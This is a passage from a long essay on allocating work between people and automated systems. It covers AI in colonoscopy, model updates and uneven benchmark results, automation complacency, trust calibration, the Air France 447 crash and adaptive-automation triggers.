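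A change in the patients is a likelier explanation. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the free capacity to take people from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. The busier clinics may also have worked faster, and Zhou points out that nobody reported how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

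Examinations with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, also below the 28.4% that the same clinics achieved before they had the system. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills had already declined from using AI. A shift towards patients with fewer adenomas would also lower the detection rates both with and without AI.

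These doctors also seem unlikely to have lost the skill itself. They had 27.6 years of experience on average and still did nearly half their examinations unaided. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced people would hardly change in so short a time. They use this argument to rule out other trends, but it counts against deskilling as well. Their alternative explanation, that doctors used to prompts become less focused without them, is more plausible. That would be a change of habit, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

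Later studies have not found the same fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases and counted the examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
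| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse once they no longer had the AI. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 0.93 times those in the first (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate, 0.69, lies outside that range, although the two teams counted different growths. The inexperienced doctors were still learning during the study, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss.

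*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,712 matched patients over three years at a Japanese hospital with AI in half its examination rooms. Unaided detection did not decline. A letter in reply, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that in the same data, doctors without AI found more large adenomas and found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Matching balances only what the hospital recorded, so the rooms without AI may also have received sicker patients.

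A large loss of skill after a few months of using AI therefore looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible. The letter's objection is a bigger problem for anyone dividing up work. If the objection is right, the same doctor with the same machine becomes better at finding small growths and worse at finding dangerous ones.

### When a machine's situation changes

Johnson and colleagues argued in 2011 that a machine's autonomy is a relation between the machine, a task and a situation, although engineers often describe it as a property of the machine alone, like its weight. Their example is the DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest in which driverless cars had to find their way over a course. Some cars could follow the road but not deal with traffic. Such a car is fully autonomous on an empty road but stops being so when another car appears, though nothing inside it has changed. Even a car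 that completed the course couldn't go to the shop and buy groceries. Almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if someone defines its task narrowly enough.

How well a machine suits a task also seems to depend on which doctor uses it and how carefully the clinic already works. In Pedersen and colleagues' study, AI raised the detection rate of inexperienced doctors but had no measurable effect on that of experienced ones. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. In a three-month trial at Zhou's own unit at Stanford, the rates were 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without, and the unit stopped using the AI.

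Sensors are a weak point because a program has no other access to the world. On flight 447, the automatic flight system could still have flown the aircraft with good data, but it detected faulty airspeed readings and handed control to the crew shortly afterwards. In that respect, the failure was easier to deal with than one in which the readings are wrong but plausible, because the machine then carries on without reporting anything unusual.

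Systems that learn from examples have a similar weakness when new cases differ from their training data. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech et al., 2018) describes networks that were trained on X-rays from some hospitals and tested on X-rays from others. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse at the new hospitals. They could also identify very accurately which hospital an image came from. They had used this to predict pneumonia, which was more common at some hospitals than others, but it was no help at new hospitals.

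Current models are far more general, but developers still train and test them on material that differs from their eventual work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observe in *We tried to automate Epoch* that developers sometimes train models to a benchmark, much as schools coach pupils for an entrance exam, and that benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade. A high score is then a good estimate of m for such tasks but a poor one for the task a manager wants to assign.

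### When a new version arrives

People who work with a machine gradually learn when to trust it, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that a more accurate version of a model can make the person and the model together less accurate. They measured an update's *compatibility* as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. When they retrained ordinary models on three kinds of decision, the new versions were not reliably compatible with the old. To remedy this, they penalised new errors more heavily during training, which somewhat reduced overall accuracy.

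The ferry example shows how a better machine can produce a worse result. The old autopilot docked successfully 86 times in 100 by itself and 87 times with the captain supervising. Suppose an update raises its success rate in fog from 50% to 60%, but low sun now confuses the camera, and on ten of the 80 clear dockings its success rate falls from 95% to 80%. By itself, the new autopilot averages 86.5 successful dockings in 100, up from 86. The captain has no reason to be wary of sunshine, which was never a problem before, and still takes over in half of the foggy dockings. The captain succeeds in 60% of those, the same rate as the new autopilot, so supervision no longer helps and the ferry's total falls from 87 to 86.5.

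The AI models people use today are updated every few months. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues tested six models on work from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led, both with 65% of the marks. The following month, Hong (2026) tested their successors in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. If the two rounds are comparable, Fable improved greatly at this work after its update, while GPT-6 Astra did not improve.

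*OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, its new model scored 5.2 points above its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. An average like this doesn't show whether the new model still does well at the tasks the old one did well. A model can improve on ten tasks and start failing at two others, and a supervisor most needs to know which two.

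A user may not know which model is working. The leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam left out nine of Fable 5.2's 122 tasks because a fallback model had taken over. On such tasks, a user who relies on experience with Fable 5.2 could be supervising a different model.

### The Fitts list in 2026

Fitts and colleagues compared people with the machines of 1951, and several of their comparisons have since reversed. They judged people better at storing information for the long term, but a cheap hard drive now outperforms anyone. They also judged people better at improvisation and induction, which means working out a general rule from particular cases. ARC-AGI-3 tests both, since the player has to explore unfamiliar environments and learn how they work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, as reporting that the model used its moves more efficiently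 than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Deduction was on the machines' side of the list and still belongs there, since the same model scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Speed is harder to assign. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs, and takes roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. To find out whether the machine is faster than an office worker, a designer would have to time them both, and do so again after the next release.

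People retain some of their advantage in judgement. None of the six models that Hong tested in November met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of its tasks. The models tended to settle for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* reports that the model it discusses was close to expert level in many kinds of computer work but well behind people in important parts of others, an unevenness it calls "jagged".

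A single score for a machine is of little use in allocating work when its abilities are so uneven. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, yet Fable 5.2 leads by 17 points on Epoch's own tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 5.5 points, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first across eleven specialised fields but call it bad at software engineering.

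The previous generation was just as uneven. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematical part of Epoch's index and 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Two machines with the same E[m] can have very different values of m for the task at hand, and the average does not show the difference, as with the ferry in clear weather and fog.

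Such comparisons also go out of date much faster than they did in 1951. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. A hospital or an airline can take more than six months to approve a new procedure.

### What a designer can foresee

Some of these changes can be predicted well enough to plan for. A hospital that knows defibrillation skills fade after four to six months can schedule practice before then. *Surgery and technical skill decay*, a review, describes novices who trained on a keyhole surgery simulator and still operated well on live pigs five months later. A ferry company can decide in advance who docks in fog. Software companies usually announce new versions, so a user can test one before relying on it.

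Other changes become visible only as they happen. Nobody could have known in advance when ice would form on flight 447's sensors, and nobody can tell from the average fatigue of 148 radiologists which of them slept badly. We can know when an update will be released without knowing which cases it will newly get wrong. A person or a machine therefore has to monitor performance during the work. Mou and colleagues have built an algorithm that does this from a record of an expert's recent successes and failures.

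A third difficulty, raised by Dekker and Woods, is that dividing the work changes the abilities of the people who do it. Bainbridge included this in her argument about takeovers, because an operator who rarely does the job has to do it when conditions are worst. The loss formula treats h as given, but if skill depends on practice, h depends on past allocations. Giving each task to whoever is currently better at it can therefore leave nobody good at it later.

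Suppose the ferry's captain docks only in fog, with a perfect handover each time. The total should be 93 successful dockings, but 20 dockings are too few to stay in practice, so the captain's success rate in fog falls from 85% to 70% and the total falls to 90. If the captain also docks 16 times in clear weather, where the autopilot's success rate is ten percentage points higher, the ferry loses 1.6 successful dockings. If that practice keeps the captain at 85% in fog, the ferry gains three, and the total is 91.4. The company then gets more successful dockings over the year by regularly having the captain dock in clear weather, even though the autopilot is better at it.

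Practice has to exercise the skill that is fading. The pilots Casner and colleagues studied had largely kept their ability to handle the aircraft, so flying by hand with the map display on would mostly rehearse what they could already do. They needed to practice working out where they were without the display.

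## Why do supervisors so often miss the moment to step in?

Regular practice helps a supervisor do the job well, but not recognize when to step in. To correct a bad division of work, the supervisor has to notice that the machine or the situation has changed, diagnose what is wrong, and take over well enough to improve matters. Because all three steps must succeed, a supervisor who has an 80% chance of succeeding at each one, given success at the step before, rescues the task only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512).

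Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in 1983 that automation makes all three steps harder, and called the result the ironies of automation. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate what they can, then rely on them to take over when the automation fails. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation, but the automation has removed the daily practice that would maintain that skill. Later researchers named part of this the *out-of-the-loop problem*, the loss of awareness and readiness in a person who watches a task instead of doing it.

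### Noticing a change

People's attention fades within about half an hour when very little happens, and Bainbridge notes that strong motivation does not prevent this. Managers often try to hold operators' attention by making them log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

She concluded that automatic alarms have to monitor the machine. But alarms work badly when faults are rare. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of 1,000, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in 1% of normal hours. In 1,000 hours it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those will be false. Operators who learn from experience will come to doubt it. Somebody also has to notice if the alarm stops working.

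Automation can also hide a fault while it develops. If a tank springs a slow leak, the controller opens the inlet a little further to keep the level steady. The level on the display looks normal until the inlet is fully open and the tank begins to empty. People's performance tends to decline gradually as conditions worsen, which admirers of the Fitts list counted as a human strength. Bainbridge thought engineers should not design machines to decline this way, because a machine that fails obviously is easier to supervise.

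Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, measured how well people catch faults a machine misses. In a simple flight simulation, 24 adults kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the computer missed one, the participant had ten seconds to press the right key.

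For half the participants, the computer caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, 14 of 16 for some and 9 of 16 for the rest. For the other half, it alternated between those two rates from block to block. People with the alternating computer were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with the constant one went on missing many of them. Whether the constant rate was high or low made no significant difference, even though people had plenty of reasons to watch a computer that missed seven faults in every block. In the last 20 minutes, the computer stopped correcting faults altogether. The participants who were used to constant reliability then improved, but they never caught up with the others.

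*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments of this kind with 40 participants. The difference between constant and varying reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. When watching the gauges was the only task, however, people caught the computer's misses very efficiently, regardless of its reliability.

The name "complacency" therefore seems slightly unfair. A person with three tasks has to neglect something, and the gauges a computer is already monitoring are a reasonable choice. The results are still discouraging, because one of the main attractions of supervisory control is that it frees the supervisor for other work. They also suggest that steady performance lulls people more than good performance does. Real autopilots fail far less often than the computer in these experiments. Parasuraman and colleagues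 expected the same problem at reliabilities of 99% or more, but did not test this.

Many drivers now supervise a system that steers and keeps its distance from the car ahead. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe mixed findings on whether drivers look away from the road more with the system engaged, and on whether supervising it is less demanding than ordinary driving. Some studies found that drivers looked away much more often.

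Short tests may miss part of the effect, because drivers take time to get used to a system. In a small trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with lane-centring as at the start. In 2024 the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, reported on crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, including 59 in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, long enough for an attentive driver to brake. Crash records leave out the times when a driver stepped in and prevented a crash, so they can't show how often supervision fails.

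Leaving people part of the work may keep them more alert. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment that split the job of finding and firing on a target between a pilot and a computer. When the computer located and identified the target but the pilot controlled the weapon's release, pilots responded faster on a monitoring task than they did under full automation.

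### When trust is out of date

A supervisor who watches closely still has to judge whether the machine should keep the task. In the early 1990s Lee and Moray studied this judgement with a simulated pasteurisation plant, which operators could run by hand or automatically. Operators' trust in the automation fell after a fault and recovered only gradually. They generally used the automation when they trusted it more than their own manual control, and switched to manual control otherwise.

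In the ferry example, the captain should take over when h is greater than m. A supervisor can only compare estimates of h and m, as Lee and Moray's operators did, and estimates built from experience lag behind the true values. Lee and See, in a 2004 review, call trust *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can actually do. They also ask how quickly trust adjusts when that ability changes. Supervisors rely on a machine too long when they trust it too much and abandon it too soon when they trust it too little.

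The same captain can make both mistakes in turn. Suppose a scratched lens lowers the ferry autopilot's success rate in clear weather from 95% to 60%, while the captain still succeeds 85% of the time. The captain's trust in the autopilot starts at 95%, and each week it moves a fifth of the way towards the success rate the captain observes. Trust falls to 88% after one week and 82.4% after two, so the captain relies on the less reliable autopilot for two weeks before taking over.

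A technician then replaces the lens, and the autopilot works as well as before. But the captain now docks by hand and sees none of the autopilot's successes, so trust in the autopilot stays at 82.4%, just below the captain's 85% confidence in docking by hand. The ferry loses ten successful dockings in every hundred until somebody persuades the captain to try the autopilot again. A supervisor who stops using a machine also stops getting evidence about how well it works, so a mistaken judgement can become permanent.

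Trust that suits one situation can also be misplaced in another. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile, and the crew had very little time to check. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot units operated largely automatically and that the Army trained operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, in which a person would be too slow. But in Iraq, allied flights outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one, so a target labelled a missile was much more likely to be a friendly aircraft than in the war the system was designed for.

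### Diagnosing the problem

A supervisor who knows that something is wrong must then work out what it is. Bainbridge observed that people who control a process by hand remember the predictions and decisions they have already made about it rather than raw readings, and that this knowledge takes time to build up. In plants run by hand, operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to act at once lacks most of that knowledge.

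The machine's decisions may also be too hard to check. A computer can weigh more variables than a person can, faster and by more exact criteria, so nobody can verify each decision in real time. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if a company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, that judgement is a doubtful test of the computer's work, which is why Bainbridge called the operator's task impossible.

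That seems slightly too strong, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, a person may see that a computer's route leads into a storm. Her argument applies best where a bad decision looks much like a good one until its effects appear. For those cases, she drew the awkward conclusion that the computer would have to work in a way and at a pace that the operator could follow, even if this made it less efficient.

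In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested whether a lack of awareness slows recovery. An expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, helped people with a navigation task and then failed. They measured people's *situation awareness*, which is roughly knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Lower awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people lost less awareness when they kept more control over the task.

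Endsley and Kiris point to a shift from active to passive processing, as when a passenger who has travelled a route many times still can't drive it. The automation could have caused both the poor awareness and the delay, so their result doesn't quite prove that one caused the other. But it suggests that if people understand a situation better when they have to make choices in it, telling them to watch more carefully is only a partial remedy.

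### Taking over

Bainbridge illustrates the last step with an operator who moves a plant from one steady output to another. An experienced operator makes few adjustments, and the output rises smoothly to the new level. A beginner overshoots and corrects too far, so the output swings above and below the target. An expert who is out of practice may control the plant like a beginner after taking over.

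The clumsy control that results from faded manual skill then makes the fault harder to diagnose. When the output swings, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was too large. Each extra correction also adds work when the operator already has too much to do.

Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She saw this partly as a matter of confidence and status, since skilled operators know they can take over. Her suggestions included letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them simulator practice. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she also wanted training to cover general strategies.

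Her other remedies depend on how much time there is to respond. If shutting down is cheap and simple, the plant should shut down automatically. An aircraft in flight can't shut down, but its crew can practise a few responses until they can do them without thinking, which gives them time to work out what has happened. If a process can fail within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

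Short periods of watching seem to do little harm. In another experiment, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had people work by hand for ten minutes, gave one of their three tasks to a computer for the next ten, and then returned it to them. They did not perform significantly worse afterward. Ten minutes is much shorter than an ocean crossing, so the result is reassuring mainly for systems that often switch control between person and machine.

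### Does more automation make recovery harder?

If watching a machine makes people slower to recover when it fails, giving the machine more of the work should improve ordinary performance but make failures worse. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. DOA stands for *degree of automation*, which rises when a machine does more of a function, or when it decides and acts as well as gathering information.

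They had tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies. For each study, they ranked the systems from least to most automated and checked whether other measures rose or fell with that ranking. A value near 1 means the measure rose consistently with automation, a value near −1 means it fell consistently, and 0 means no consistent relation. One of the studies was an experiment by Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) with a simulated telerobot, the kind of machine for which Sheridan first proposed supervisory control. Another, by Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), tested working air traffic controllers.

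| Evidence | Routine performance | Recovery after failure | Workload people reported | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average across the studies | 0.51 | −0.34 | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Endsley and Kiris, navigation | – | −0.84 | 0 | −0.84 |
| Kaber, Onal and Endsley, telerobot | 0.32 | −0.41 | −0.78 | −0.63 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman, air traffic control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The telerobot results match the predicted trade-off on every measure. With more automation, people performed better in routine work and found it easier, but they knew less about what was happening and did worse when they had to resume control. In the navigation experiment, more automation reduced people's awareness without lightening their workload. The analysts recorded only which differences were statistically significant, so the values reflect an effect's consistency, not its size, and a value of −0.84 might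 mean a delay of one second or thirty.

Recovery seemed to suffer most when a machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. The average here was −0.90, although only two of the six studies in that comparison seem to have measured recovery. In the meta-analysis, each increase in automation seemed to add some risk. This gives little support to the common assumption, described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, that a medium degree of automation is the best compromise because it keeps the person partly involved.

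Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that 14 of the 18 studies had used students. One of the other four tested military personnel on work outside their expertise. They argued that a pattern found among students with a few hours' training could not guide the design of a power station, and that the few studies of realistic work had found little evidence of that pattern.

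Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, reported results from expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. Crews carried out test procedures under four conditions, ranging from manual work to a high degree of computer automation. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled the failure no worse than crews with less, and they scored better on the researchers' measure of situation awareness.

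Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because the valve had failed but the computer that helped the crews had not. The study measured awareness by asking operators which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Wickens and colleagues also doubted that eight crews per condition were enough to show there was no effect, and pointed out that the study had not measured routine performance for comparison with performance during the failure. The operators' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation.

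The point about the valve matters most for allocating work. Jamieson and Skraaning's result suggests that more automation need not harm trained crews when the plant fails and the automation keeps working. In that situation, crews have no reason to take work away from the computer. They need to do so when the computer itself becomes unsuitable, and most of the evidence about that still comes from students doing simplified tasks. The plant study gives good reason to doubt that the effect is as large among professionals as in the laboratory, but it doesn't show that the effect disappears.

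### Air France 447

Before Air France flight 447 crashed on 1 June 2009, its professional pilots took over from automation that really had become unsuitable. In its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the BEA, France's air accident investigator, reconstructed the flight almost second by second from its recorders. The Airbus A330 was cruising at night at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit about eight minutes before the trouble began, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

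The pilots were paying attention. They had discussed the weather ahead, turned slightly to the left, reduced speed and switched on the engine de-icing. The co-pilot who was flying had warned the cabin crew to expect turbulence. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected.

| Time since the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The co-pilot in the right-hand seat takes control and raises the nose |
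| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again, at 223 knots, and the aircraft is climbing |
| 46 seconds | A stall warning begins to sound continuously; the pilot applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
| About 1 minute | All three speed displays agree, at 185 knots |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns; the aircraft is soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
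| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The A330's flight computers normally prevent a pilot from stalling it. Without reliable airspeed readings, the computers had switched to a mode with fewer protections, so the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude just as pilot errors became more dangerous. The loss of reliable airspeed readings had made both the machine and the crew less suited to the task.

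The crew noticed the first change, since the autopilot's disconnection was unmistakable, and they identified the loss of airspeed within 11 seconds. But the pilot raised the nose to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, so the takeover went wrong before they could diagnose anything. The BEA found that the crew never connected the false speeds with the procedure for them, and later never recognised the stall. Better vigilance would have helped little, because the automation determined when the handover happened.

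The supervisor's three steps therefore happened in the wrong order, because the crew was given control before anyone had diagnosed the problem. Bainbridge recommended a well-practised response for such cases, to give the operator time to think. The aircraft had been cruising steadily with its nose about 2.5 degrees up. Keeping roughly that attitude and the same thrust would probably have held it near level flight while the pilots worked out what had happened, and the left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds.

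The crew also missed a second change, from false readings to true ones. By the time all three displays agreed, about a minute after the disconnection, the pilots had little reason to believe them. The stall warning added to the confusion because it stopped after 54 seconds, when the measured speeds became invalid, although the aircraft was still deep in the stall. When the pilot later lowered the nose, correctly, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. A pilot who judged each action by the warning could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

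Inexperience is only part of the explanation. The co-pilot who was flying had 2,936 flying hours, but the other co-pilot had 6,547 and the captain 10,988. Total flying hours are also a poor measure of practice at flying by hand. In the previous 30 days, the co-pilot who was flying had flown 61 hours, with two take-offs and one landing.

All three pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed during the 2008–2009 training season. If trainees know beforehand which fault is coming, such an exercise teaches them how to respond to it but gives them no practice in recognising it.

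## Can the system itself detect when work should change hands?

On flight 447, the automatic flight system handed control to the crew without being asked. It was right to stop flying on bad data, but its rule for handing over control did not depend on whether the pilots were ready. *Adaptive automation* gives more of these decisions to the machine. The machine changes the division of work according to criteria that designers set in advance, and in most versions these criteria concern the person's state. Since supervisors often miss the moment to step in, a computer that checks every few seconds might do better.

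### From cockpit aids to workload

Adaptive automation grew out of the University of Illinois cockpit project, in which Rouse and his colleagues began to ask why a task should belong to only one performer. Inagaki dates the idea to 1974. Rouse recalled that the team had at first worried about getting the technology to work rather than about how pilots would interact with it. Once they saw that a computer could do a task at some times and leave it to the pilot at others, it was easy to extend the idea to varying the kind of help. Rouse called this adaptive aiding.

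In 1977 he proposed moving work when needed to keep the operator's workload close to an optimal level. Operators can perform very well under a heavy load for a while by neglecting whatever seems less critical, but their performance drops if the load lasts too long or they get another minor task. When they have too little work, their attention slips. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping the person within a band of "proper" workload, so the automation should scale back when things become quieter.

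Workload is a stand-in for h, the person's chance of success. Rouse's criterion omits m, the machine's chance of success, which causes problems later.

The US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, then tried the idea in a large programme called the Pilot's Associate. Several pieces of software worked together to assess the aircraft and the outside world, work out how a new threat affected the mission plan, and choose what to show the pilot. The programme uncovered many gaps in the technology. Rouse concluded that nobody could design an adaptive aid without thoroughly understanding everything else the pilot was doing.

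### Waiting for an event

The simplest trigger is an event that the designer has listed beforehand, such as an approaching missile. In Inagaki's version of the rule, if event E occurs while the person is performing function F, the automation takes over F. The designer assumes that E will make the person's workload unacceptably high, so the system only has to detect E, not measure the person.

The change that follows can take several forms. Under what researchers call emergency logic, the machine takes over without the operator's approval. Under executive logic, it carries out every step up to the decision and leaves the person to approve it. A third form automates only the less critical displays so that the operator can concentrate on the important ones. Aegis, a combat system on warships, uses a small set of rules to select its mode. In one mode, the operator controls everything. In another,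 the system prepares the weapon but a person presses the fire button. In the fully automatic mode, the system defends the ship by itself, because an attack may leave too little time for a person to complete the necessary actions.

An event trigger fails when something happens that isn't on its list of events. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation in adaptive function allocation*, thought it unlikely that designers could ever predict most of the conditions that affect a pilot. The trigger also responds the same way for every operator, although the same event can overwhelm one and barely trouble another.

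But the designer of an event trigger can choose events that affect the machine, an advantage that critics tend to overlook. On the ferry, a visibility sensor and the rule "if there is fog, the captain docks" would give the full 93 successful dockings in 100, provided the handovers went perfectly, and nobody would need to know how busy the captain was.

### Measuring the operator

A measurement trigger responds to the person actually on duty. The system may track performance, such as errors or reaction times, and take over a task when performance falls below a criterion. It may instead record physiological signals, including heart rate, pupil size and the brain's electrical activity. These signals are attractive in supervisory control because a supervisor may do nothing visible for long periods, which leaves little performance to measure. The machine can then take over the whole function or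 only part of it. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu compared these two strategies under both performance and heart-rate triggers.

In the best-known demonstration with physiological signals, Wilson and Russell (2007) had people operate simulated drones. They trained neural networks to recognise high workload from each operator's signals, and the system gave help when a network detected it. Performance improved by roughly half in the demanding periods. In any such experiment, some of the gain may come from having more help. To show that the timing matters, researchers need a comparison group that receives the same help at the same moments, regardless of its own signals.

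A system can measure a change only after it has happened. Suppose a system averages workload over the last 30 seconds to smooth out noise, and takes over a task when the average passes 70 on a scale of 100. If the true workload jumps from 40 to 80, the average will take 22.5 seconds to reach 70. With a ten-second average, the delay falls to 7.5 seconds, but the system will react to more brief spikes. On flight 447, the takeover went wrong within about ten seconds, so even a fairly quick trigger would have fired too late.

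People also differ. Inagaki points out that at the same level of demand, some operators have capacity to spare while others are at their limit, so an algorithm tuned to the average operator suits neither. Operators also cope with pressure in different ways, for instance by dropping different tasks. Personal calibration helps, as in Wilson and Russell's study, but it takes time and has to stay accurate when the person is ill or tired. Some operators also won't welcome sensors that monitor them all day.

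Performance can be hard to interpret even when the system measures it well. Scallen and colleagues argue this for combat pilots, who are in the aircraft partly to deal with situations nobody foresaw. If designers can't say in advance what the pilot should do, they can't write a criterion that separates good flying from bad. A sudden dive, for example, could be a mistake or an attempt to escape. Scallen and colleagues preferred to combine information about the pilot with information about the aircraft, and possibly the mission.

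Nearly two decades after Wilson and Russell's experiment, physiological signals are still hard to use outside carefully controlled tasks. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a report from the US Army's aeromedical laboratory, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) describe real-time physiological monitoring as noisy, variable from person to person and dependent on context. They considered turning raw signals into a usable command technically infeasible for now, and built their trial around a model instead.

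### Predicting the operator's state

A model trigger estimates how busy the person is, or soon will be, from the work itself. One early model, by Walden and Rouse in 1978, treats the pilot as a single clerk serving a queue, where each customer is an event that needs attention. A large error on the flight display goes to the front. The longer the queue, the stronger the case for letting the computer handle some of the events.

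Other models estimate how badly two tasks interfere. Talking on the radio is harder while reading a message than while steering, because talking and reading both use language. A third approach tries to infer what the pilot intends. The program compares the pilot's actions with a library of scripts, then looks for a plan that would explain any actions that don't match. It treats any actions it still can't explain as possible errors.

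A good model could find *leading indicators*, signs that appear before performance on the main task suffers. Inagaki cites an experiment by Kaber and Riley (1999) in which people did a demanding control task alongside a less important one. A computer monitored their performance on the secondary task and helped with the main task when that performance declined. This help improved their performance on the main task. The approach makes sense because overloaded operators tend to neglect less important work first, but it wouldn't work for an operator who keeps up both tasks equally until performance on both collapses.

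Vogl and colleagues used a model to estimate workload in a trial with 24 qualified Army aviators. The aviators performed four tasks at once in a simple flight simulation: tracking a moving target, managing fuel, answering radio calls and responding to warning lights. The researchers had calculated a workload score for each of 192 combinations of task states. The system looked up these scores during the session so it could display the workload of the previous ten seconds and project it five seconds ahead.

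When the workload rose above a red line, the system picked the task whose automation should reduce the workload most. When the workload fell below a green line, the system picked a task to give back. The system made these changes itself in half the sessions and only suggested them in the other half.

The computer could project five seconds ahead because it had the script of the session, which a real helicopter would not have. The scores were also based on the tasks rather than the person, so an exhausted pilot and a fresh one would have received the same score in the same situation. This is a reasonable shortcut for an experiment about handovers, but it leaves out the variation between people that measurement triggers are meant to capture.

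### Why a trigger needs two thresholds

The red and green lines solve a problem that Scallen and colleagues described in 1995. When a pilot's workload rises above a threshold, the automation takes over a task. The workload falls, so the automation gives the task back, which pushes the workload over the threshold again. Control can pass back and forth indefinitely, and the pilot may turn the system off.

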